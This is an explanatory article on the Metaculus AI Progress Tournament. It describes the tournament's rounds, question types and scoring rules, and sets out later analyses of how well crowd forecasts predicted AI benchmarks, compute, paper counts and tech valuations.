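# The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament and crowd forecasts of AI benchmarks

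## What was the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, and how did it work?

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament (officially Forecasting AI Progress) was a public competition to predict how fast artificial intelligence would advance. It opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. Entrants gave probabilities for numbers that anyone could look up later, such as the best score an AI system would reach on a given test by June 2021, or how many papers on computer vision would appear in a year. Forecasting closed in April 2021. The last results that counted toward prizes came in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT.

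The host, Metaculus, is a website where thousands of people forecast events in science, technology and politics. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. It resembles a prediction market, but instead of trading shares in an outcome, with the price serving as the forecast, people submit probabilities directly and the site combines them.

The tournament began as a set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019) records a $100,000 contract awarded in July of that year. Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, recommended the contract, and Open Philanthropy filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. The public notice doesn't break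 down the sum, so it is unclear whether it included the prize money. Given its early date, the contract may also have paid for a smaller Metaculus series on AI in late 2019 and early 2020.

Open Philanthropy gave a larger contract, of $121,124, to Hypermind, a French and American company that runs prediction markets, to collaborate with Metaculus. The same questions ran in parallel on Hypermind's site. Its public contest on AI progress to 2023 ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021, with 26 questions and about $7,000 in prizes, the trade outlet ActuIA reported in *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Metaculus's tournament rules barred entrants from answering the same questions on Hypermind, which kept the two crowds separate.

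### Rounds and prizes

Metaculus split the forecasting into three rounds and named each after a term from statistics or machine learning. The main questions in each round were about where things would stand 6, 12 or 24 months after the round opened.

| Round | Open to forecasts | Main target date | Questions | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | December 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 14 June 2021 | 29 | $7,000 |
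| Hill Climbing | Mid-January to mid-March 2021 | 14 January 2022 | 29 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | Mid-February to mid-April 2021 | 14 February 2023 | 30 | $7,500 |

Entrants had about two months for each round and could revise their forecasts until it closed. The horizon (the time from a question's closing to its resolution, when the true answer was decided) was therefore about 4, 10 or 22 months, shorter than the headline figures. The question counts in the table come from Metaculus' *Contests*, a list of the site's old competitions. Prieto's total is 111, probably because he counted each date separately when a question covered several.

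Metaculus's pages give different start dates for the Deep Learning round, and the two in January are almost certainly wrong. A notice to entrants gave mid-January, and a later page for the round, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2021), gives 14 January 2021. But one of the round's questions, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), opened on 14 February and closed on 14 April, and the old contest list gives 13 February. A January start would also have given entrants three months instead of the two the rules allowed.

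The main tournament page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), gives 1 May 2023 as the end of the whole event, two years after forecasting closed. The end date was probably that late because Metaculus could not rank the Deep Learning round, or the tournament overall, until the two-year questions resolved in February 2023.

The top five forecasters in each round shared that round's prize money. The largest award, the Bayes Prize, split $20,000 among the five best forecasters across all three rounds, with $7,500 for first place. The remaining $6,500 went to essays. Metaculus named the essay award the Dreyfus Prize after Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his writing on the limits of AI, and accepted entries only in early 2022, according to its *AI Progress Essay Contest*. Each essay had to use at least three Metaculus forecasts. More than 20 people or teams entered, according to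 Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*. One winner, writing as AABoyles, examined whether AI had surprised the site's forecasters since 2016, and found that AI had succeeded at code generation and StarCraft sooner than they expected, while progress in poker and protein folding had not surprised them.

### Four kinds of question

Most of the questions asked for a number, and Prieto sorts them into four categories.

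The first is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score any system has reached by a given date. In a typical question, entrants had to predict the state of the art on COCO as of 14 February 2023. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs in which a system has to find objects and draw boxes around them. Other questions covered reading comprehension, image classification and an Atari game.

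One compute question was about how much graphics performance per dollar the best available GPU would offer. GPUs are the type of chip on which developers train most AI models. Other questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers or the largest training run to date.

The third category consists of paper counts. In each question, Metaculus asked how many papers in a particular subfield would appear between two dates on arXiv, the public server where AI researchers post their work. One question, for example, covered reinforcement learning papers from December 2020 to the start of 2031. The economic indicators included the share of US GDP contributed by software and information services, and the stock market value of particular technology companies.

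Many of the same quantities appeared in every round. Entrants forecast the COCO record for June 2021, then for January 2022, then for February 2023. This repetition makes it possible to compare the same crowd's forecasts of the same measure over different time horizons.

### Entering and combining forecasts

For each question, forecasters used sliders to draw a probability distribution over a range of possible answers. The basic shape is a logistic distribution, a symmetrical hump much like a bell curve, which the forecaster can shift, widen or narrow. The interface described by Metaculus accepts up to five such humps with different weights. Someone who thought a record would probably stand, but that a big jump was possible, could put a tall hump at the current score and a low, wide one above it. Some questions confined all the probability to the range, while others had open ends that let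 forecasters assign some probability to values beyond them.

Metaculus merged these curves in two ways. The community prediction is a median of the forecasters' current predictions that gives recent ones more weight. The Metaculus prediction gave more weight to people with a good record and then "extremised" the result, pushing it away from the middle, which Metaculus says was meant to correct for systematic human biases. Prieto's analysis uses the Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed. The extra steps may not have improved accuracy much. For yes-or-no questions across the whole site that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the simple median. The site retired the Metaculus prediction in November 2024.

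### Scoring a distribution

Two measures turn a forecast curve and a true answer into a number, and they pick up different things.

The log score measures how much probability the forecast had placed near the truth, compared with a uniform forecast that spreads probability evenly over the question's range:

log score = log₂ (forecast density at the true value ÷ uniform density)

On a question with a range from 0 to 100, the uniform forecast puts 1% of its probability on each point. If the true value is 62 and a forecaster's curve has a density of 4% per point there, that density is 4 times the uniform forecast's. Since 4 is 2 squared, the score is 2 bits. A density of 1% would score 0, and 0.5% would score −1. A confident miss lowers a forecaster's score far more than a confident hit raises it.

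The score uses a logarithm so that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the need for such a rule with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were the probability given to whatever happened, a forecaster who answered 5% would average 0.80, while one who gave the honest answer of about 17% would average 0.72.

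The outcome percentile shows whether the crowd's forecast was too low or too high. It is the share of the crowd's probability that lay below the true value, so 50 means the true value equaled the crowd's median. On some benchmarks, such as perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text), a lower number is better. Prieto reversed the percentiles for those, so a figure above 50 always means faster progress than the median forecast. If the crowd is well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with about one in ten above 90. A cluster near 100 would mean that the crowd repeatedly underestimated progress.

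The two measures diverged on the COCO question for 2023. The Metaculus prediction had a median of about 63.5, with half its probability between 60.9 and 66.2. The true record was 65.4, which was within that range and at the 78th percentile, so progress was somewhat faster than expected. Yet the log score was slightly negative, at −0.17, because a uniform forecast put a little more density on 65.4 than the crowd did. This can easily happen when a question's range is narrow, so log scores from questions with different ranges are hard to compare.

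Contestants competed for Metaculus points, which combined a score against a fixed baseline with a score against the other forecasters. For yes-or-no questions, the points at any moment were a(N) × L + b(N) × B, where N is the number of forecasters, L is the log score relative to a 50% guess and B is the result of a notional bet against everyone else. With 30 forecasters, a was 60 and b was 30. Numerical questions used the same mix of absolute and relative reward. Metaculus averaged the points over the whole time a question was open, so an early forecast earned more than an equally good late one, and forecasters could gain by updating when news arrived.

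### The questions that did not count

To win a prize in a round, an entrant had to forecast every question in that round, and to win the Bayes Prize, every question in the tournament. This rule stopped people from forecasting only the questions they found easy. It also applied to a group of long-range questions that didn't affect anyone's score.

Metaculus' notice to entrants, *Forecasting AI Progress*, called these questions "out-of-sample", meaning they would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes. The organisers made the questions compulsory to collect forecasts over many time-frames and see how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. Some of the questions extend to 2030 or 2031.

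It is not entirely clear which questions counted towards the prizes. Metaculus' early notice to entrants set the cut-off at about mid-February 2022, but the nearest target date in the Deep Learning round was February 2023. Applied literally, the cut-off would have left no questions on which to award the round's $7,500 in prizes. In the round's final ranking, also in Metaculus' *Contests*, the totals for everyone who answered the full set include 26 of the 30 questions. Hypermind's contest on progress to 2023 also had 26 questions. The two-year questions therefore evidently counted, and the other four were presumably the long-range ones.

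Entrants who wanted the prize money therefore had a reason to answer the long-range questions but no financial reason to think hard about them, since a few seconds with the slider met the requirement. Metaculus promised to track everyone's accuracy on these questions, and the essay contest was to draw on them, so entrants still had some motivation from pride and curiosity. But the tournament's forecasts for 2030 deserve less trust than its forecasts for 2022, even apart from being harder to make.

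The requirement for complete entries probably also reduced the number of competitors. The Deep Learning ranking lists 76 people, but only 25 of them forecast all 26 scored questions, and many of the rest answered just one. To be eligible for a prize in either of the two later rounds, entrants also had to leave at least three comments, which may have put off a few more.

### Questions tied to no decision

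In November 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, used the tournament as an example of what he thought had gone wrong with AI forecasting. He argued that a forecast is most valuable when somebody needs it to make a decision. For example, a person thinking of founding a company can use an estimate of the odds of success. It is much harder to say who would act differently on learning the number of language-processing papers posted by 2030 or the software industry's share of GDP in that year, which were among the first questions he found on the tournament's list. He suggested asking instead whether particular safety research agendas would succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would come to judge its own AI safety grants, though he conceded that these might work less well as forecasting questions.

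That concession matters because the organisers had set out to learn how best to combine predictions. The announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, describes the event as a "proof of concept" and promises a "massive dataset" of forecasts over a range of time-frames for this purpose. Good questions for such a dataset can be asked again at 6, 12 and 24 months, and have undisputed numerical answers that will still be published years later. Paper counts and benchmark records meet these requirements, but the success of a research agenda does not, because reasonable people would disagree about how to resolve the question.

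Sempere's objection applies more strongly to the organisers' other stated aim, using the forecasts to build "a map of the future of AI". A dataset can be excellent for studying forecasters without helping a funder much in deciding what to do. Open Philanthropy had paid for the work as part of its programme on risks from advanced AI, but none of the four categories measured risk. The closest measure was a count of papers on AI safety and interpretability.

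## Did the forecasters expect too much progress or too little?

The forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, paper counts and technology share prices. When Prieto published his analysis in July 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. He found no evidence of bias when he pooled them, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

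Prieto's pooled test used each question's outcome percentile, where a figure above 50 means faster progress than the crowd's median. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the actual spread of the percentiles and the even spread that a well-calibrated crowd would produce. The gap was small enough to be due to chance. He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average percentile in each category. The benchmark interval was entirely above those for compute and paper counts, and it overlapped the economic one by only two points. In a regression with benchmarks as the baseline, the other three categories all had lower percentiles, with p-values below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps that large less than 1% of the time.

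Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted these results, but he published the spreadsheet behind them. The averages in the table and the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations from that spreadsheet.

| Category | Questions | Average outcome percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
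| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 |

The crowd often expected too little progress on benchmarks. Fifteen of the 32 results fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution; a calibrated crowd would have had about eight there. Most of these misses were small in absolute terms, and in the largest, the median forecast was 8% below the result.

### Anchoring on the current record

The forecast for the COCO object-detection record in January 2022 is typical. The median was 58.9, with half the probability between 57.6 and 62.1, and the result was 63.3, at the 93rd percentile of the forecast. The record had already reached 58.7 by June 2021, so the median implied almost no progress over the following seven months. Prieto looked at the history of COCO records and saw no unusual jump in 2021 that could explain the miss. The simple community prediction was slightly closer, at 59.3, according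 to Metaculus.

Over shorter periods, forecasters stayed even closer to the current record. For June 2021, the crowd put half its probability on COCO scores between 57.3 and 57.6, effectively predicting no change over four months. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record. On an index of image-classification performance, the forecast started close to the eventual result, then gradually fell as weeks passed without news. Prieto thinks people read too much into the lull. AI researchers often time their papers for big conferences, so a few weeks without new results are weak evidence that progress has slowed.

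Metaculus's method of combining forecasts may have made this worse. On One Billion Word, a language-modelling benchmark, a new record arrived a few days before the January 2022 question closed. The Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records, formed a narrow peak around the new score, while the simple community prediction stayed more spread out. Researchers then beat that record.

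Anchoring doesn't explain every low forecast. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, the crowd's forecast for June 2021 stayed below the top score already on a public leaderboard the whole time the question was open. Prieto could not work out why, but he noticed that the question's description implied a starting figure that did not match the leaderboard. Forecasters who relied on the description would have guessed too low, whatever pace of AI progress they expected.

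### Why the underestimate faded

The average percentile for benchmarks was 77 for questions due in June 2021, 65 for January 2022 and 47 for February 2023. The crowd underestimated progress over four months but not, on average, over 22 months. The mix of benchmarks varied a little between dates, but the average for the seven that appeared on all three dates fell similarly, from 80 to 67 to 50.

The decline is partly due to records that stopped improving. WikiSQL tests whether a system can turn a question in plain English into a database query. The median forecast for February 2023 was 91.6%, but the result was 87.8%, the same as in June 2021. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the record was 90.94% on all three dates. The best eligible score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was 43,791 in both January 2022 and February 2023, when the crowd's median was about 1.5 million. Without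 these three benchmarks, the averages for the three dates would be 78, 77 and 63, so the benchmarks account for about half of the decline.

Researchers had probably lost interest in these leaderboards, though the scores alone can't prove it. Even a tiny improvement would have set a new record, but none came for 13 to 20 months. Over roughly the same period, the COCO record rose from 58.7 to 65.4, so AI research in general had not stalled. SQuAD2.0 is the least clear case, because systems already scored 91% and may have had little room left to improve.

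The rules of some questions probably had a similar effect. Five of the eleven benchmark questions for February 2023 counted only models "not trained on extra data", which ruled out many of the large models that were driving progress. On three of those five, the record had not changed since January 2022.

The percentiles for the stalled benchmarks also exaggerate how optimistic the crowd was. On Montezuma's Revenge, the lowest answer the question allowed was the existing record, so if the record stood, the percentile had to be 0, however much probability the crowd had put on that outcome. Prieto himself calls the zero "slightly fake". For January 2022, forecasters had concentrated their probability close to that minimum, and their log score was the highest for any question in the spreadsheet.

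The spreadsheet is inconsistent about such cases. The WikiSQL result in June 2021 was 87.8%, just below the crowd's 25th percentile, but the spreadsheet lists it as 50 instead of a number under 25. It does the same for a disappointing result on WikiText-103, another language-modelling benchmark. Recording all five of these results as 50 would change the averages for the three dates to 77, 70 and 56, and recording them as 0 would change them to 67, 65 and 47. The underestimate fades either way, but it may not have disappeared.

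### How strong is the evidence on benchmarks?

Prieto's p-values are calculated as if the questions were independent, but they are not. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 measures, most of which appear in two or three questions. One paper that raises the COCO record in 2021 can push up the results for all three dates. Two of the 13 measures are composite indices, which presumably overlap with some of the others.

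A rough correction is to average the percentiles within each measure first and then across the 13 measures. The overall average barely changes, at 62, but the 95% interval widens to between 45 and 79, so it includes 50, the value for an unbiased crowd. Much of that width comes from the three zeros for Montezuma's Revenge, and replacing them with 50s narrows the interval to between 56 and 78. The crowd probably did underestimate benchmark progress, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value below 0.01 suggests.

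When Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, asked whether the bias might be a statistical artefact, Prieto said he was only about 80% sure that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He expected them to have learned from the experience and become more bullish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters have since overestimated progress on at least one major benchmark.

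### Papers, chips and share prices

The crowd expected 9,582 papers on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) in the year to January 2022. The actual number was 8,066, at the 2nd percentile of the crowd's forecast. According to Prieto, forecasters had expected the exponential growth of earlier years to continue, but growth was surprisingly weak.

The forecasters made similar mistakes on computer vision and reinforcement learning. The nine questions about these three large fields have an average percentile of 8, compared with 39 for the eight questions about smaller fields, such as AI safety and few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples).

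Forecasters overestimated paper counts, and the error grew over longer periods, which is consistent with their assuming too high a growth rate. On average, the actual counts fell at the 34th percentile of the forecasts for the period ending in June 2021, the 20th for January 2022 and the 13th for February 2023. Prieto reasonably doubted that counts over about six months reveal much about AI progress, because they may depend more on the conference calendar than on underlying growth. But if conference dates explained the overestimate, the error should have shrunk over longer periods.

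The worst compute forecasts were about graphics performance per dollar. For January 2022, the crowd expected the best available GPU to provide 68.8 points per dollar on a standard graphics test, but the result was 23.2. Prieto blames a spike in GPU prices, as the pandemic disrupted supply chains and cryptocurrency miners bought up chips. The spike did not last, and Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* gives a later figure of 80.1, which is missing from Prieto's spreadsheet.

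Since the causes were temporary, Prieto considers the evidence of bias much weaker on compute than on benchmarks. But removing the two GPU questions only raises the compute average from 24 to 30. The crowd also overestimated the six other results that measured an amount of computing. For the one most relevant to AI, the largest training run by February 2023, the median forecast was about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days and the result was about 32,000. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day of work at a million billion calculations per second.) The only two compute results above the median were for the US share of the world's supercomputing, which does not measure AI progress.

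Many of the compute questions used the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto points out that these machines mostly run numerical simulations, and that some of the fastest don't have GPUs. An overestimate of TOP500 performance is therefore weak evidence about the computing power available for AI.

Two forecasts account for most of the economic overestimate. The crowd's median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was $1.84 trillion, but the actual value was $1.05 trillion. The forecast for a fund of technology shares was 64% too high. Share prices had slumped in 2022, but Prieto thought the Alphabet forecast was surprisingly bullish even without the slump. The other eight economic questions average 46, which is close to no bias.

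These results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical impact lag behind. Prieto raised that possibility but did not endorse it, because he doubted the non-benchmark measures. He also noted that most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this pattern may already have been out of date when he wrote.

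He adds that when forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic, with the result more often below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. His public spreadsheet doesn't support this, as it has 14 results below the 10th percentile and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. Still, 14 is twice the number expected from a calibrated crowd.

### An earlier study pointed the other way

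In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined Metaculus's AI questions and found weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. He looked at 41 yes-or-no questions asking whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of 11 or fewer occurring would have been about 2.5%. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, which makes a low total less surprising.

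Dillon found no overall bias on the 16 numerical questions, with progress faster than expected on eight and slower on eight. But the forecasts were far too narrow. Only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, compared with the eight expected from a calibrated crowd.

Dillon's questions overlapped little with the tournament's. The tournament questions that Prieto analysed all asked for numbers, so none can be among Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions. A few of Dillon's numerical questions could be from the tournament's first round, which had begun to resolve a month earlier. But he cannot have included all 24 questions from that round that eventually resolved, because his entire numerical sample was smaller than that. Dillon did use questions from the separate Metaculus series of late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto also analysed the 34 of those that had resolved and found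 no evidence of bias.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because in both, part of the apparent overestimate of AI came from expecting researchers to care more about a particular test than they did. A yes-or-no question about a new development resolves "no" if nobody attempts it. Dillon found cases in which performance on a task had barely improved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it, and another in which a system met the technical requirements but its developers had not submitted the work to a journal, as the question required. Something similar probably happened with WikiSQL.

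### The questions still open

Prieto's analysis left 42 questions without a clear answer. At least a dozen of the long-range ones are still open in early December 2026. One that has resolved is about miniImageNet, a test of recognising a new kind of object from a single example. The community expected the record to be 88.1% in December 2024. According to Metaculus, it was 86.11%, the same as in February 2023.

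Several of Metaculus's benchmark forecasts for 14 December 2026 look too optimistic. The median forecast for miniImageNet is 91%, almost five points above the long-standing record. On WikiText-103, where lower scores are better, the record was 14.8 in both January 2022 and February 2023, and the median forecast is 9.1.

The median forecast for the image-classification index is 204 in Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020). If the index kept rising at its pace between June 2021 and February 2023, it would reach only about 148. Forecasters could update their answers until February 2025, so they had time to notice the slow pace. If these forecasts turn out too high, the most likely reason is again that researchers had moved on to other tests.

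The forecasts of paper counts are harder to judge. The latest estimate in Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) is 7,121 for 2021 through 2026, compared with 1,211 in the two years to February 2023. For that estimate to be right, the yearly number since then must have averaged about two and a half times the earlier rate, which is plausible given the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT.

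The crowd's forecast for supercomputers still looks much too optimistic. In Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021), the median forecast for June 2030 is 49.9 exaFLOPS, or about 50 billion billion calculations per second. The fastest machine in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.198 exaFLOPS, twice the record of November 2022. If the record keeps growing at the same rate, it will be about 5 exaFLOPS in June 2030, a tenth of the median forecast.

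## How much better than chance were the forecasts?

On average, the tournament's forecasts were better than chance, though not by much. Prieto calculated a mean log score of 0.701 bits for the 69 resolved questions, where a uniform forecast would score zero. This corresponds to putting about 1.6 times the uniform density on the true value. A forecaster could get the same score by correctly ruling out 38% of the range and treating the rest as equally likely. About 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat the uniform one.

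The average score for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the uniform density, which is equivalent to ruling out 78% of the range. The tournament's forecasts scored below that average, although Prieto had assumed that prize money would make people more careful. He suggested that the AI questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less effort.

### A few questions move the average

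Prieto did not publish averages by category, but his spreadsheet has the score for every question, and it yields these figures:

| Category | Questions | Beat the uniform forecast | Mean log score | Median log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 19 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 8 | 1.21 | 1.70 |
| Compute | 10 | 7 | −0.60 | 0.87 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 14 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
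| All | 69 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Compute has a negative mean because of the two questions on GPU prices, which scored −8.07 and −5.67. Without them, the mean for the whole tournament rises to 0.93. Without the two questions on Montezuma's Revenge, it falls to 0.54. If the 69 questions were independent, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 0.2 to 1.2. Many overlap, so the real uncertainty is larger. The crowd very probably beat the uniform forecast, but the margin could be anywhere from small to moderate.

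On the Montezuma's Revenge question for February 2023, the community's median forecast was 1.08 million, about 25 times the actual result, according to Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021). Yet the forecast earned 156 points out of a maximum of 183 under the site's current points system. The result was the lowest value the question allowed, and enough forecasters had put probability on that value. Others expected a huge jump, and 39% of the probability was above 1.5 million. The log score depends only on the density at the true value, so the crowd lost no extra points for how far off the rest of its forecast was.

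The WikiText-103 and WikiSQL questions for June 2021 also scored above 5 bits. In all four cases there was apparently no new record, and the crowd had placed much of its probability close to the old one. The other 28 benchmark questions average 0.04 bits, which is no better than chance. Leaving out the top four is harsh on the crowd, because it drops the best forecasts and keeps the worst, and correctly predicting that a record will stand deserves credit. But it suggests that forecasters were much better at predicting which records would stand than how far the others would move.

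### The range matters as much as the forecast

The log score on a numerical question depends on the range that the question's writer chooses. On Metaculus, one question about the number of AI safety papers in the year to January 2022 had a range of 150 to 1,700. The uniform forecast therefore treated 150 and 1,600 papers as equally likely. The actual number was 560, and the crowd scored 2.59 bits. If the range had been twice as wide and forecasters had drawn the same curves, the uniform density would have been half as high and the score exactly one bit higher.

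Doubling every range in the tournament would likewise have raised the mean from 0.70 to 1.70 bits, even if the forecasters knew no more about AI. Ranges 2.8 times as wide would have closed the 1.47-bit gap between the tournament and the site-wide average. Prieto's comparison does not adjust for the width of the ranges.

Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus and so had an interest in the answer, raised two other objections in the discussion under Prieto's analysis, one of them about the 70% figure. Suppose someone forecasts the sum of two fair dice and gives every total its exact probability. A uniform forecast gives each of the 11 possible totals a probability of 1 in 11. The exact forecast gives the totals from 5 to 9 more than that and the others less, so it beats the uniform forecast only two times in three. Its average log score would be about 0.19 bits, well below the tournament's 0.70.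 A low score can therefore result from an outcome that is hard to predict as well as from poor forecasting.

Prieto liked the example but drew a different lesson from it. He thought someone who knows the dice are fair has a better starting point than a uniform distribution and should be judged against that. He had assumed that a uniform forecast, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, was the best starting point available for the tournament's questions. That assumption seems too generous to the crowd for paper counts, because anyone could look up the previous year's total.

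The other objection was about timing. Many of the tournament's questions closed 10 or 22 months before the answer came, which is unusual on Metaculus. When a question stays open until shortly before its resolution, forecasters can keep updating as the answer becomes clearer, which improves the closing score. Prieto had scored only the closing forecast. Mühlbacher thought it would be fairer to average scores over the whole time a question was open, though he expected broadly similar results. Prieto agreed that timing was an important caveat if the usual gap between closing and resolution was well under a year. The figure of 2.17 is therefore a poor standard for judging the tournament.

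### The "near chance" dispute

A similar argument had arisen at Metaculus a few months earlier. In March 2023, Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* examined the site's yes-or-no questions using the Brier score. For a single question, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

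The community prediction averaged 0.126 across the site but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence", which Grilo described as close to random. He also noted that the Metaculus prediction did much better there, at 0.168, and that other categories also contained AI questions.

Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 of its resolved AI questions.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
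|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50%, or uniform) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score. It turns a numerical question into a long series of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible value x: will the result be x or less? The CRPS is the average Brier score over all of them, with the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

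CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[result ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is x or less, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the actual result is x or less and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for a near miss. On a question with a range of 0 to 100, a forecaster might put almost all the probability on 60. If the result is 62, the forecaster's CRPS is about 0.02, far better than the 0.10 of a uniform forecast. If the result is 95, it is 0.35, worse than the uniform forecast's 0.29. The log score would be terrible in both cases, because the forecaster put almost no probability on either result.

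This explains much of the difference in tone between Prieto, who wrote that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", and Metaculus, which said its forecasts robustly outperformed the baseline. The 88 numerical questions included the tournament's, which probably made up most of them, so the two analyses largely score the same forecasts in different ways and aren't independent evidence. By CRPS, the community prediction had 44% less error than the uniform forecast. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the chance of doing as badly as the baseline was below 0.1%. But the CRPS also depends on the range, because widening the range makes the crowd's misses smaller relative to it.

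The numerical results are also evidence against extremising. The simple community prediction beat the Metaculus prediction on both CRPS and log score (0.969 to 0.842 on log score). A co-author of the analysis explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions and that extremising had increased this overconfidence. Since Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction, a simple median might have done better than his 0.701.

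Metaculus' defence is weaker on yes-or-no questions. It correctly pointed out that even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability p will average a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. It then simulated the 64 questions, assuming the community prediction was perfectly calibrated, and got a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. It concluded from this that nobody could call the forecasts "near chance".

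The forecasts were modestly better than chance. Their Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.207, which is 17% lower than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. Metaculus didn't estimate how likely this difference was to arise by luck. Good calibration is weaker evidence that the forecasts beat chance, because a forecast can be well calibrated and still uninformative. For example, if half of all questions resolve "yes", a person who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated.

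None of the 64 yes-or-no questions came from the tournament, so this half of the dispute doesn't directly bear on it.

### Would a simple rule have done as well?

Beating a uniform forecast or a coin flip shows that the crowd knew something, but not that it knew more than a person could work out from past data in a few minutes.

*Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, April 2023) used a slightly tougher baseline, Laplace's rule of succession. For each new yes-or-no question, the rule gives a probability of (1 + number resolved "yes") ÷ (2 + number resolved), counting earlier questions in the same categories. If three of ten earlier questions had resolved "yes", the forecast for the next would be 4 ÷ 12, or 33%.

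On AI questions the rule scored 0.248, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The community prediction scored 0.210 and the Metaculus prediction 0.160. Metaculus' own figure for the Metaculus prediction was 0.182, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In two categories of seven questions each, the rule beat the community prediction but not the Metaculus prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) took the overall result as evidence against the view that AI is impossible to predict, but noted that forecasters had a smaller advantage on AI than on other subjects. The post quoted only the 0.160 figure, not the less favorable 0.182.

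Grilo noted that the community's score of 0.210 is what someone would get by giving 54% to every event that went on to happen and 46% to every event that didn't. He doubted that moving from 50% to either number would usually change a decision. The real forecasts varied more, and some were confident and right.

The obvious comparison for the crowd's numerical forecasts is a trend line with a margin of error based on how far past results had strayed from the trend. Neither Prieto nor Metaculus scored one. A trend line would probably have beaten the crowd on COCO and on PASCAL-Context, an image-labelling test, where the new results were in line with several years of progress. It would have done worse than the crowd on the leaderboards where progress stopped. It would probably have been wrong in the same way as the crowd on papers about natural language processing, and it could not have predicted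 the spike in GPU prices. A proper test would fit each trend using only the data available when the question closed. Without one, the tournament's scores are no evidence that the crowd could beat extrapolation.

### Horizon and crowd size

Prieto found no relationship between how far ahead a forecast looked and its log score, with or without an adjustment for category. The mean score was 0.80 for questions about June 2021, 0.56 for January 2022 and 0.73 for February 2023.

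This result is weaker than it sounds. The 95% interval for the effect was −0.002 to 0.002 bits per day. Over the roughly 20 months between the shortest and longest horizons, that allows a change of up to about 1.2 bits in either direction, which is more than the crowd's entire advantage over chance.

The absolute errors grew. Half of the median forecasts were within about 1% of the result for June 2021, about 5% for January 2022 and about 10% for February 2023. The log score stayed level partly because the short-range forecasts were often too narrow, and partly because at least some of the longer-range questions had wider ranges, which make the uniform forecast easier to beat. On the software industry's share of US GDP, for example, the crowd was 2% out for early 2021 and 5% out for late 2022, but its log scores were 1.91 and 1.92.

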